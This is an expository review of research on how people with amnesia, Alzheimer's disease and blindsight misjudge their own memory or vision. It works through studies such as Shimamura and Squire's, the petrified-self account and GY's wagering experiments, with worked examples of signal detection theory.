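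The third measure concerns individual memories. In a feeling-of-knowing task, people try to recall answers, judge whether they would recognise the ones they could not recall, and then take a recognition test. Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may still be confident of picking it from a list. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested 22 people in one experiment and 16 in another, and found that these judgments predicted recognition fairly well.

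Overall accuracy and accuracy about particular items are different things. *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* calls them calibration and resolution. Suppose two people each fail to recall 12 answers, predict that they will recognise six of them, and do recognise six. Both are perfectly calibrated. But one recognises five of the six answers she expected to and one of the others, while the other person recognises three of each. A simple score for resolution, the Hamann coefficient, is

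(correct predictions − wrong predictions) ÷ all predictions

The first person made ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, so she scores (10 − 2) ÷ 12 = 0.67. The second made six of each and scores 0, no better than tossing a coin.

A feeling of knowing can also be wrong in a healthy person. Koriat (1998), in *Metamemory*, argues that people infer from clues whether they know something, rather than inspecting the stored memory directly. A question on a familiar subject might therefore make someone feel they know the answer when they do not. Feeling-of-knowing judgements also do not measure what a patient believes about their memory in general. A patient could accurately sort the hard questions from the easy ones and still deny having a memory problem.

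### Equally poor memory, different judgement

In 1986 Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire used the feeling-of-knowing task to test whether amnesia by itself impairs people's judgement of their own memory. They ran one experiment on general knowledge from before the study and another on newly learned material. In both, patients with Korsakoff syndrome judged their memory less accurately than the comparison group did. Other amnesic patients, who had no sign of frontal lobe damage, judged theirs with normal accuracy.

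*The neural basis of metacognitive ability* points out that the Korsakoff patients recognised about as many answers as the other amnesic patients. This matters because people with worse memories might have less to base their judgements on. The two groups had similar memory loss but differed in their ability to judge what they would recognise, so memory loss alone cannot explain the loss of that ability.

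The extra damage is most likely in the frontal lobes. *Memory, amnesia, and frontal lobe dysfunction* (Schacter, 1987) describes an earlier study in which Squire gave amnesic patients two lists of sentences and later asked which list each sentence came from. Korsakoff patients did worse at this than healthy people who, tested after a longer delay, recognised just as many sentences. They also did worse on tests sensitive to frontal damage than the other amnesic patients, who included people who had received electroconvulsive therapy and N.A., a man with an injury to the thalamus, deep in the brain. Korsakoff patients who scored higher on the frontal tests tended to be better at identifying the list, but not at recognising the sentences.

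Trouble remembering when things happened and in what order could keep people from noticing that their memory has got worse. In an experiment Schacter reviews, Huppert and Piercy showed people pictures on two consecutive days, then asked whether they had seen each one that day or the day before. Healthy people answered "today" for 68% of the pictures they had seen once that day and 9% of those they had seen three times the day before. For Korsakoff patients, both figures were 36%. Somebody who cannot tell a recent lapse from an old one might well conclude, like Korsakoff's patient, that their memory has always been poor.

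Conversely, people with frontal damage but no amnesia can be poor judges of their own memory. Together with the amnesic patients who are aware of their memory loss, they show a double dissociation between memory and the monitoring of it. There may be more than one monitoring process, since Schnyer and colleagues found that damage to the lower inner part of the right frontal lobe made feelings of knowing less accurate but did not affect confidence judgements.

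Shimamura and Squire tested judgements about single items, but other patients show a similar division in their general beliefs about their memory. N.A. described his problem as "not knowing whether I will remember something when I need to". H.M., who became severely amnesic after surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides, also knew that he had a memory problem, though nobody formally measured how well he understood its extent. In 1985 Vilkki described five people with severe memory disorders after an artery burst at the front of the brain. Only the three who were unaware of their memory problem had frontal damage.

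The link with frontal damage is not perfect. Alexander and Freedman examined 11 patients who had survived the same kind of burst artery. Four of them were unaware of their memory loss for a time but had no frontal damage visible on a scan, though scans may miss some frontal damage.

Transient global amnesia better fits the link between frontal lobe damage and unawareness. It seems to affect the memory areas of the temporal lobes and spare the frontal lobes, and patients are often aware of their memory loss and upset by it. In 1966 Evans described a man of 60 who got dressed after a bath, looked puzzled, and asked whether he was going mad because he could not remember anything. But most of the patients Hainselin and colleagues questioned did not report a memory problem.

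Time may also help patients become aware of their memory loss. N.A. and H.M. had lapses for years and heard about their memory from other people, and even someone with a very poor memory might retain some of this.

Repetition also helped a man whom Schacter, Glisky and McGlynn studied after a burst artery. For about 18 months he admitted at most to a "slight" problem and insisted that he could return to his job as a manager. The researchers repeatedly had him predict how many words and actions he would recall, then discussed the results with him. His predictions became more realistic, and so did his answers to general questions about his memory. But he mostly did not apply this knowledge to particular situations, least of all at work.

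### What has to happen for a lapse to change a self-image

The Cognitive Awareness Model, which Agnew and Morris proposed for Alzheimer's disease, divides the process into parts that can fail separately. It grew out of an earlier model of Schacter's, according to *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*. Take a man who asks his daughter when she is coming to visit and hears that she told him an hour ago:

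1. Information about the failure arrives, here from the daughter.
2. A store of knowledge about himself, which the model calls the personal database, supplies the expectation that he remembers such things.
3. A comparator, like the one proposed for movement, finds that the failure does not fit the expectation.
4. An updating process changes the entry in the database to "I forget what people tell me."
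5. A further system makes the result conscious, so that he can report it.

Published versions of the model differ on the order of these steps. *Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain* uses the order given here, in which the comparator passes a mismatch on to awareness. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* describes a version in which the man would first become aware of how he had performed, and the comparison would follow. The order changes the predicted effect of a broken comparator. If awareness comes first, he could know that he had just failed and still not see that this was unlike him.

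Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, distinguish three kinds of anosognosia on this basis. In executive anosognosia the comparison fails, and in mnemonic anosognosia the database does not change. Primary anosognosia results from a breakdown in the connections that awareness depends on. In the simplest version of the model, where awareness follows the comparison, patients should respond differently to a failed memory test:

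| Fault | Just after the test | An hour later | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator misses the mismatch | "It went well" | "My memory is fine" | No sign of having noticed |
| Database does not change | "It went badly" | "My memory is fine" | Adjusts for a short time |
| Result does not reach awareness | "It went well" | "My memory is fine" | May hesitate, become upset or avoid the task |

An interview an hour after the test could not separate these faults, because all three patients would give the same answer. Asking both right after the test and an hour later can identify the failure to update. In one experiment that Lenzoni and colleagues describe, people with Alzheimer's disease judged their performance more accurately after a memory test than before it, but an hour later their estimates were as inaccurate as they had been before the test. The woman at the party showed the same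 pattern over a night instead of an hour.

Other patients' self-assessment does not improve even briefly. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Benke and Karagiannis in which almost half of the patients with mild Alzheimer's disease overestimated their memory and did not revise their judgement after direct feedback. Either a failed comparator or a refusal to believe the feedback would explain this.

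Some evidence also suggests that the brain can detect errors that the person does not notice. Razafimahatratra and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical responses to mistakes in people who later developed Alzheimer's disease. The earliest response was relatively normal, but a later one, which researchers associate with consciously noticing an error, was weaker than usual. This is consistent with the brain detecting errors without the person becoming aware of them, but the weaker response could also mean that the people cared less about their mistakes.

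Lenzoni and colleagues regard failed updating as the main fault in Alzheimer's disease. *Episodic Memory Impairment Mediates the Loss of Awareness in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Gagliardi and Vannini, 2022), the largest test of this idea, partly supports them. It used data from 895 people: 362 without impairment, 422 with mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline that leaves people largely independent) and 111 with dementia. People with more amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, tended to be less aware. Memory for events accounted for part of that link, mainly in mild cognitive impairment, but executive function did not.

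However, their measure of executive function was the Trail Making Test, in which people join numbers and letters in alternating order. A person could do that quickly and still be bad at comparing a memory lapse with an old opinion of themselves. Brain scans also suggest that the frontal lobes matter more than this result implies. Many of the studies that Lenzoni and colleagues review found less frontal tissue or activity in unaware patients, and several found weaker connections between the frontal lobes and the hippocampus. A weak connection could keep new memories from reaching the monitor or keep the monitor's results out of memory, so the scans are consistent with either fault.

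### The petrified self

If people with Alzheimer's disease stop updating what they know about themselves, they should be left with a self-description that used to be accurate. Mograbi, Brown and Morris called this the petrified self in 2009. People with Alzheimer's disease generally remember long-established facts about their lives ("I run the household accounts") for longer than they remember recent events, so they tend to keep the old description and forget the events that contradict it.

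This can explain why patients who misjudge themselves often judge other people well. In 1985 Reisberg and colleagues interviewed 25 people with Alzheimer's disease and their spouses. Beyond the early stages, the worse the patients' memory became, the less trouble they reported. They still described their spouse's memory accurately, which the researchers took as a sign that the patients were protecting themselves from bad news. But the spouse's memory had probably changed little, so an old opinion would still be correct. A better test would ask patients about a friend whose memory had declined after the patients became ill. They should notice the decline if they are protecting themselves, but miss it if they have stopped updating their opinions.

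The patients are less fixed than the metaphor implies. Lenzoni and colleagues cite research in which people with mild dementia could still tell a coherent life story and worried more than healthy people about whether they were the same person as before. Training and practice can also change how patients think and behave.

Some patients also show implicit awareness of their memory loss, in that they may change their behaviour or become distressed when they fail. Such a reaction shows that a failure has registered, but not that the patient secretly knows about the disease, because a person can be upset by one difficult question without knowing that they have struggled with hundreds like it.

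### Awareness in the years before dementia

The largest study of changes in awareness took place in Colombia, among families with a gene variant that causes Alzheimer's disease in middle age. Carriers develop mild cognitive impairment at about 44 and dementia at about 49. Vannini and colleagues compared 396 carriers with 1,983 relatives without the variant. The participants did not know which group they were in.

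Carriers reported more memory problems than their partners did until the age of 35, about 14 years before the expected onset of dementia. From the age of 43 they reported fewer. Unawareness therefore appeared six years before dementia, but only about a year before the typical age of mild cognitive impairment. It followed measurable memory loss, since carriers' scores on a word-learning test differed from their relatives' from the age of about 21.

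Between the ages of 20 and 60, people without the variant also reported more problems than their partners did, so the early concern was not a sign of the disease. Everyone in the study had a parent with the variant, which is reason enough to pay attention to one's memory. The researchers also inferred the timings mainly by comparing people of different ages, not by following each person from concern to dementia.

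Two studies that did follow people over time found that awareness declined later. Vannini and colleagues report that Wilson's group followed 239 people who developed dementia and found that their awareness was stable until an average of 2.6 years before dementia, then fell quickly. Hanseeuw and colleagues found that people with mild cognitive impairment began to report fewer problems than their partners did 3.2 years before dementia. Most of these were ordinary cases of Alzheimer's disease in older people, who may differ from carriers in their forties.

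The most recent survey of the evidence, published by Tsouvala and colleagues in August 2026, covers 42 studies from the previous ten years, 14 of which followed people over time. The studies consistently find reduced awareness of memory problems in people with dementia, but they conflict about earlier stages. Several report that healthy people with amyloid in their brains are unusually alert to memory problems, while others report that such people already underestimate them. López-Martos and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their data, awareness rose as amyloid began to accumulate, then fell once it passed a threshold, so studies of people on different sides of that threshold would get opposite results.

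Low awareness also seems to predict decline. In one study in the survey, people with memory-related mild cognitive impairment were 2.86 times as likely to progress to dementia within two years if their awareness was impaired. In another, Bastin and colleagues followed 44 people for four years. Of these, 23 developed Alzheimer's disease, and everyone with anosognosia was in that group.

Bastin's group had also given them a feeling-of-knowing task, reported in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*. Healthy people recognised 74% of the recently learned items they expected to recognise and 30% of those they did not expect to. For the people who went on to develop Alzheimer's disease, the figures were 52% and 50%, so their expectations had almost no predictive value. Their recognition was also much worse, at 10.1 items out of 20 against 15.8. Unlike the patients in Shimamura and Squire's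 comparison, these groups did not have equal memory, which may explain some of the difference in judgement.

When researchers measure awareness as the gap between a patient's and a partner's ratings of the patient's memory, the gap may predict decline more because of the partner's rating than the patient's. Suppose two men both rate themselves 10 on a complaint scale, and their wives rate them 10 and 25. The gaps are 0 and −15, and the second man is more likely to decline, but only their wives' observations differ. *Spouse-Appraised Memory Functioning Predicts Memory Decline Better Than Subjective Memory Complaints* supports this reading. Among the Colombian carriers, too, partners' complaints matched test scores more closely than the carriers' own did (correlations of 0.64 and 0.46).

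Awareness does not always keep falling after the onset of dementia. *Changes in awareness of condition in people with mild-to-moderate dementia* describes a study in which 39.5% of people had low awareness at the start. A year later, a fifth of these had improved, while 38.3% of the others had developed low awareness. In a three-year study, awareness declined in 39% of people and improved in 16%. Improvement is hard to explain if awareness depends only on memory, which steadily worsens. The patient may have been assessed on a better day or gradually accepted what others say, or a carer may have become used to the lapses and reported fewer of them.

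### People who complain of poor memory but test normally

Some people are convinced that their memory is failing although they do well on tests. Clinicians call this subjective cognitive decline when the person has a persistent sense that their memory has worsened. In functional cognitive disorder, people have troublesome lapses that no brain disease explains. *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* considers whether the problem lies in how they judge their own memory.

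Someone with a good memory could still come to believe it is poor by dwelling on failures. If the woman at the party still remembers nine names out of ten, but lies awake over the tenth and never thinks about the others, her stored evidence will consist almost entirely of failures. She will then underestimate her memory, just as she would overestimate it if she forgot every failure. *Measurement of Dimensions of Self-awareness of Memory Function* notes that anxiety, depression and fear of dementia can all contribute to complaints of poor memory.

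Other people may notice their memory loss before tests detect it. A lawyer who used to remember every detail of a case can lose much of that ability and still score in the normal range, because the test compares her with other people and not with her younger self. Verfaillie and colleagues studied people with subjective cognitive decline and found that those with more amyloid were more likely to be worried about their memory (odds ratio 1.76), though their complaints were not more severe overall.

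A single test cannot show whether someone who complains of memory problems is anxious or has noticed a real decline, but their partner's opinion may help. In Hanseeuw and colleagues' study, healthy people who reported more problems than their partners had noticed in them were no more likely to decline later. A complaint may therefore be less worrying when the partner does not share it.

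## Blindsight: correct guesses about stimuli that patients say they do not see

People with blindsight guess correctly about things they report not seeing, so they underrate an ability they still have. People who worry about their memory despite normal test results may also be underrating an ability, but in blindsight the cause is brain damage.

### Routes that bypass the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex (V1) lies at the back of the brain. Its right half receives signals about everything to the left of the point a person is looking at, and its left half about everything to the right. Losing V1 on one side therefore causes hemianopia, or blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. Clinicians map this blind field by asking the patient to stare at a fixed point and press a button whenever a small light appears elsewhere.

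Most signals from the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, reach V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus, or LGN. But Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, counts ten places in the primate brain that receive signals from the retina. The routes that bypass V1 are much smaller than the main one, but they contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

Two of these routes could support blindsight:

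- One runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that helps to direct the eyes. It continues through a relay called the pulvinar to visual areas beyond V1.
- The other runs through cells in the LGN that survive the loss of V1 and connect directly to later visual areas. These include area MT, which processes movement.

Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, review evidence for both pathways. Two macaques did worse on tests of blindsight when researchers blocked signals from the colliculus to the pulvinar. In other monkeys without V1, temporarily shutting down the LGN stopped both the brain's responses and the animals' reactions to stimuli in the blind field. In a study of 17 people with damage to V1, everyone with blindsight still had the connection from the LGN to MT.

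Healthy people also use such routes, for example to follow a moving object with their eyes, without being aware of what the routes contribute. If the same routes produce blindsight, the damage may have destroyed the part of sight that people can report on and spared a part that they could never report on, rather than disconnecting sight from self-assessment.

### From a monkey called Helen to patient DB

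Monkeys can still tell some lights and patterns apart after surgeons remove V1, whereas people with damage to V1 say they are blind. For a long time this looked like a difference between species.

A year after Lawrence Weiskrantz removed V1 from a rhesus monkey called Helen, she seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey sat and played with her, offering her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. *Phenomenal consciousness* reports that within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, within a week she could touch a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. According to *Roots of blindsight*, work on monkeys showed that such recovery depended on sustained practice.

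Researchers cannot ask a monkey what it sees, so they reward it for responding correctly. In the 1970s they began to test people in a similar way. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with the first demonstration of blindsight, in 1973. Their patients said they saw nothing in the blind field but could still indicate where a stimulus was. According to Derrien and colleagues, the patients did this by moving their eyes towards it.

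A year later Weiskrantz and three colleagues published their experiments with a patient known as DB. Overgaard and Mogensen (2014) describe the main ones in *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. When DB had to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed in his blind field, his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached for it with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance, and did better with larger stimuli.

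If the researchers had recorded only DB's eye movements, they might have concluded that he had hardly any vision left in the blind field. Both a person's competence and their self-assessment can therefore look very different depending on how researchers measure them.

Later studies found abilities that seem even stranger in people who report seeing nothing. Stoerig and Cowey measured how sensitive three patients were to light of different colours in their blind fields. Their sensitivity was up to ten times lower than normal but varied across the spectrum in the normal way. Another patient, GY, could name colours in his blind field without any experience of colour. He lost the left side of V1 in a road accident at age eight, so he is blind on the right. He has taken part in many of the best-known blindsight experiments.

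### Why a guess reveals more than a yes or no

In a forced-choice test, the patient must pick one of a fixed set of answers every time, however unsure they are, and cannot answer "I don't know."

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faint light on the left produces 6 units of activity for the left side and 4 for the right, and that a person reports a light only when the activity reaches 20. This person says no when asked whether there is a light, but can answer "left" when asked which side it is on, because that only requires comparing 6 with 4. The activity varies between flashes, so some answers will be wrong, but over many flashes most will be right.

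Researchers know how often someone with no information would be right, so they can calculate how surprising a score is. These are the odds when there are two equally likely answers:

| Guesses | Correct | Probability of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% |
| 30 | 21 | 2% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.004% |

A score of 70% is much stronger evidence of blindsight after a hundred guesses than after ten. Patients therefore have to sit through long, tiring sessions of guessing about things they cannot see. Weiskrantz thinks this is why most studies have tested only a few people, very intensively.

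Healthy animals also do better when they have to choose. Osako, Sakurai and Hirokawa (2018), in *Subjective decision threshold for accurate visual detection performance in rats*, trained three rats to put their noses into a left or right port to match the side where a light had flashed, or to stay at a central port if there had been no light. The rats missed about 20% of the brightest lights and 80% of the dimmest. On half the trials, a shutter closed the central port half a second after the flash, so a rat still waiting there had to choose a side. In these forced choices, all three rats chose correctly more often than chance when the light was bright or medium, and one did so even with the dimmest light.

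A correct guess by someone who reports seeing nothing therefore does not prove blindsight, and some researchers think that the patients, too, see faintly but do not call it seeing. GY is unusual in how accurate he can be while still reporting that he sees nothing.

Some patients are uncomfortable guessing, so researchers have also developed tests that do not require it. An unseen flash in the blind field can slow a patient's response to a visible flash on the healthy side. The pupils also respond to patterns and colours in the blind field, even when the total amount of light stays the same.

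### Stray light, eye movements and surviving cortex

Critics suggested early on that ordinary sight might explain the correct guesses. Most patients are blind in only one half of the visual field. Light aimed at the blind half might scatter inside the eye and reach the healthy half, or the patient might glance at the target.

The natural blind spot of each eye provided a good control for scattered light. If patients detect a target only through its scattered light, they should also detect it when it falls on the blind spot. Weiskrantz reports that patients could not detect such a target on the blind spot but reliably detected it in the surrounding blind field. Researchers also monitored the patients' eyes continuously to rule out glances at the target. GY kept his eyes still while he used his hand to copy the straight and curved paths of a target moving through his blind field.

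Surviving visual cortex is harder to rule out as an explanation. Fendrich and colleagues used equipment that kept the image on the same part of the retina even if the eyes moved. One patient could detect stimuli without awareness in an island of the blind field one degree across, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, but not in the area around it. A scan showed that a little of V1 had survived, but not whether it served the island. The same group later tested more patients and again found that the remaining ability was patchy (*Islands of residual vision in hemianopic patients*, 1997).

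*Blindsight in Subjects with Homonymous Visual Field Defects* also gives reason for caution. Its nine participants took three kinds of test, with stray light and eye movements well controlled. Only one had blindsight, in two separate areas. This person's damage was in the optic radiation, the fibres that lead to V1, so some of V1 may still have been working.

GY is the main human counterexample. A scan showed that V1 on the damaged side was gone except for a part that serves the centre of vision, where he can see. When he viewed moving stimuli well away from the centre, another scan detected activity in MT and elsewhere but not in V1. Researchers also tested him with the same kind of eye tracker as Fendrich's group and found no islands.

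Monkeys retain some vision even after confirmed removal of all of V1. Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that results from monkeys may not apply to people. Islands of surviving cortex probably explain blindsight in some patients, but they could explain how GY follows a target anywhere in his blind field only if he had many of them in the right places.

Weiskrantz accepts that only a minority of patients with V1 damage have shown blindsight. One likely reason is that strokes and injuries usually extend beyond V1 and may destroy the areas that the other routes supply. Another is that researchers may use the wrong stimulus, so a patient who fails one test may still have blindsight. GY performed at chance when a patch of light appeared gradually, under conditions that work well for normal sight, but almost perfectly when it appeared only slightly more abruptly.

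### A walk down a corridor

TN has no healthy half of his visual field, so neither scattered light nor a quick glance could have helped him by bringing the target into one. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008, in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, that scans had found no working visual cortex on either side.

Researchers put barriers along a corridor and asked TN to walk down it. According to Hanover College, they told him the corridor was empty and he would not need his cane. He agreed reluctantly, and a researcher walked behind him in case he stumbled. TN sidestepped a box, avoided a tripod and got to the end. Since he thought there was nothing in the way, he had no reason to feel for obstacles.

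TN might have used echoes, as some blind people do. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* calls this extremely unlikely because the corridor was silent, but does not rule it out. A walk in complete darkness would test this more directly, since he could still use echoes but not light. A single filmed walk also does not show how often he would succeed.

In daily life TN still relies on a stick and a guide. Overgaard and Mogensen point out that people with blindsight generally need prompting before they react to visual information, and appear completely blind in ordinary life. TN walked unaided only because someone told him to. If people judge that they cannot see, they have little reason to act on visual information, so a mistaken self-assessment may keep them from using some of the ability they have left.

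### A feeling that something happened

Some people with blindsight say they experience nothing in the blind field, while others have a feeling that something happened there. Researchers call these type 1 and type 2 blindsight. Garric and colleagues have proposed a third pattern, which they call blindsense.

| | Forced-choice guesses | What the patient reports |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Better than chance | No experience |
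| Type 2 | Better than chance | A feeling that something happened, but not normal sight |
| Blindsense | At chance | A non-visual feeling when a stimulus is present |

One person can show both type 1 and type 2 blindsight. In an experiment that Weiskrantz describes, a spot moved in one of two directions in GY's blind field. GY used two keys to indicate the direction, guessing if necessary, and two others to indicate whether he had had any experience of the event, however slight. As the spot's contrast with the background fell, he reported an experience much less often but still judged the direction accurately. When the spot moved at less than 15 degrees per second, he reported no awareness but also judged its direction well.

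The two types therefore describe how somebody responds to a particular stimulus better than they describe different kinds of patient. The experiment also shows that GY's reports changed with the stimulus and were not always "no", so he must have had some information about what was happening in his blind field, although it was a poor guide to how well he would do.

GY's awareness of fast movement raises the question of whether people need V1 to be aware of seeing. During one brain scan he correctly judged the direction of a moving bar and said he did not see or sense it but "knew" it had moved. Giaschi and Good (2003), in *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage*, describe someone who reported seeing fast movement but not slow. Scans showed activity outside the areas that normally respond to motion, which suggests that this patient's brain had reorganised.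 GY was also injured as a child, so neither case shows what an adult could become aware of after a stroke.

Evidence for blindsense comes from a five-point scale that ranges from not having seen anything to having clearly seen and identified something, with "I felt something" in the middle. Garric and colleagues found that half of their patients were more likely to report a sensation when a stimulus was present, even though these patients performed at chance in forced choices about it.

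This is hard to explain, because anyone who reliably feels that a stimulus is present could use that feeling to guess that it is there. Perhaps the patients ignored the feeling because the forced-choice task was about vision. Derrien, Garric and their colleagues acknowledge that blindsense is still disputed.

### Monkeys that touched a light and then classed it as no light

Weiskrantz's monkeys could respond to light without V1, but nobody knew whether they were aware of the light. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tried to find out by giving monkeys a way to report that there had been no light. These monkeys had lost V1 on one side only, so each had a healthy half of the visual field for comparison.

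Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, sets out the two tasks:

1. The monkey pressed a square in the middle of a touchscreen, and a light flashed briefly in one of the four corners. The monkey got a reward for touching that corner. It was right more than 90% of the time, even when the light was in its blind field.
2. The procedure was the same, except that sometimes no light appeared. The monkey then had to touch a large white square on its healthy side.

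In the second task, monkeys with an intact V1 kept touching lights on either side. Monkeys with V1 damage touched the white square when a light appeared in the blind field, as though no light had appeared.

In a follow-up study, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*, Cowey and Stoerig (1997) first measured how bright a light had to be for each monkey to locate it. Even when a light in the blind field was bright enough to locate, all three monkeys still classed it as a blank.

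Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected in 2006 that the second task was more demanding because the monkeys had to remember an extra rule. They argued that the monkeys might have concentrated so hard on the healthy side that they did not notice a light they would have seen in the first task. Allen-Hermanson thinks this unlikely, since damage to V1 should not impair working memory, but agrees that the two tasks do not settle the matter. He proposes having monkeys make both responses to the same flash, much as GY did with his four keys.

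He also finds it puzzling that the monkeys stopped touching lights in the blind field when they could still earn a reward for it. This may be because the monkey had to choose a corner in the first task, whereas in the second it could answer "nothing", as the rats could before the shutter closed. The monkeys therefore behaved as one would expect in blindsight, but this does not prove that they experienced nothing. They could also have chosen the white square because they had a faint impression that was unlike a normal light.

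### Betting on a guess

People may understand words such as "see" and "aware" differently, and may have no particular reason to report a vague impression. Persaud (2009) explains in *Post-decision wagering* how bets are meant to avoid both problems. A person makes a judgement and then bets on whether it was right, and someone who knows that an answer is correct should bet as much as possible. The neuroscientist Christof Koch adds in *Betting on Consciousness* that asking people to reflect on their awareness may alter it.

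In 2007, Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked GY to decide whether there was a pattern of light in his blind field, then bet the equivalent of one or two dollars on his answer. He won the stake if he was right and lost it if he was wrong. According to Scientific American, he was right 70% of the time but did not maximise his earnings. Persaud writes that GY did not consistently bet high when he was right.

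Someone who is right 70 times out of 100 would earn the following:

| Way of betting | Winnings after 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Always low | $40 |
| High on a random half | $60 |
| Always high | $80 |
| High when right, low when wrong | $110 |

GY could have earned $80 by always betting high, without knowing which of his answers were correct. He only had to believe that he was right more often than not. His bets therefore suggest that he underestimated his general ability and also had trouble picking out his correct answers.

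But people also dislike losing money, as Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher pointed out. Suppose losing a dollar feels twice as bad as winning one feels good. At a 60% chance of being right, the low bet is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the high bet −0.4. A person who felt 60% sure would bet low, despite knowing that the answer was more likely right than wrong. The high bet is the better choice only when the person is more than two-thirds sure. Schurger and Sher suggested letting people choose between being paid if their answer is right and being paid on a coin toss, which removes the problem.

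Colin Clifford and colleagues raised a different objection by showing that a model which uses the same visual evidence for the answer and the bet can reproduce GY's results. Persaud replied that GY would still have used that evidence well for one decision and not for the other, and that this is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. But a cautious gambler who was aware of the stimuli could do the same.

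*Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* argues that the original analysis could not detect a partial relation between accuracy and bets. Using a different statistical method, it finds compelling evidence that GY was partly aware of whether he had information about the correct answer. The experiment still shows that GY was less confident than his performance warranted, but it does not show that he lacked all awareness.

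### A man who could name objects but denied seeing them

In 1991, Hartmann and colleagues described a man who said he could not see but still had some sight, which is nearly the opposite of Anton syndrome. He had damage to both occipital lobes and the left parietal lobe. When the examiners showed him things in the upper right part of his visual field, he could name objects, colours and famous faces and read single words, answering correctly more than half the time. When they confronted him with this, he still denied seeing anything.

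Naming a face has many possible answers, so a score above 50% is far better than chance. It also takes more detailed vision than telling an X from an O. This man could therefore see more than most people with blindsight, yet he denied it just as firmly. Hartmann and colleagues suggested that the damage had disconnected his vision from an attention system in the parietal lobe. If so, his case would be the counterpart of Anton syndrome as disconnection theories explain it, because visual information would have reached the systems for naming and reading without making him believe that he could see.

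Psychiatrists have used the name "inverse Anton's syndrome" for a condition that looks similar but may have a different cause. *"I Cannot See"; Inverse Anton's Syndrome* (Chinweuba and Knynenburg, 2025) describes a 46-year-old man who walked unaided and filled in questionnaires while insisting he was blind. He had first complained of episodes of blindness at 21, when doctors diagnosed a delusional disorder. An antipsychotic cleared most of his symptoms, and he stayed well for more than 20 years, but the same drug did not help when the problem returned. His history suggests a delusion about his sight, whereas Hartmann's patient had brain damage that could have kept him from recognising what he saw.

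## Whether blindsight is unconscious vision or weak conscious vision

GY can say that he saw nothing and then correctly name the direction in which a spot moved. Either his brain used the information without his being aware of it, or he had an experience so faint and unusual that he does not call it seeing. Most researchers believe he had no experience of the spot. A few have disagreed since at least 1983, when Campion, Latto and Smith argued that people with blindsight see badly and are cautious about saying so.

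If GY had no visual experience, he described that correctly and underrated only his ability. If he had a faint experience, he also described it misleadingly.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Whether a person answers "yes" or "no" depends on how well they can tell a stimulus from a blank and how much evidence they want before saying "yes", two factors that signal detection theory separates.

Activity in the visual system varies from moment to moment even without a light, and a faint light only raises the average. A fairly high level of activity can therefore occur with or without a light, so the person has to set a level, called the criterion, above which to say "yes". Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the difference between average activity with a light and without one, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the activity varies.

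Suppose the activity averages 0 without a light and 1 with one, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity is then 1. A cautious person sets the criterion at 2.5. When there is a light, the activity has to rise 1.5 standard deviations above its average to reach the criterion, which happens about 7% of the time. The person denies seeing the other 93% of the lights.

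Now the experimenter presents the light in one of two intervals and asks which one contained it. The person can simply pick the interval with more activity, even if neither came close to 2.5. The difference between the two intervals averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so

probability of a correct choice = Φ(1 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Moving the criterion changes the person's yes-or-no answers but not these forced choices. The table assumes that half the yes-or-no trials are blanks.

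| Criterion | "Yes" to lights | "Yes" to blanks | Correct yes-or-no answers | Correct forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 53% | 76% |

The person in the bottom row seems almost blind in one test and quite capable in the other, much like someone with blindsight. But the example involves only one signal, which need not be unconscious. This difficulty is called "the problem of the criterion" in a published debate between the philosophers Ian Phillips and Ned Block.

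Researchers can correct for caution by also counting how often the person says "yes" to blanks:

d′ = z("yes" rate for lights) − z("yes" rate for blanks),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations. For the cautious person this gives −1.5 − (−2.5) = 1, the true sensitivity.

### Testing whether caution is enough

In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey used this correction to test whether GY is merely cautious. If he is, his yes-or-no answers and his forced choices should give the same sensitivity, after allowing for the factor of √2 that comes from comparing two intervals. According to Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, the two measures agreed on GY's healthy side. On his blind side, with stationary stimuli, his forced choices showed more sensitivity than his yes-or-no answers. He therefore seemed to have some information that he could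 use to choose an interval but not to say that a stimulus was there. Yoshida and Isa later found the same discrepancy in monkeys with damage to V1.

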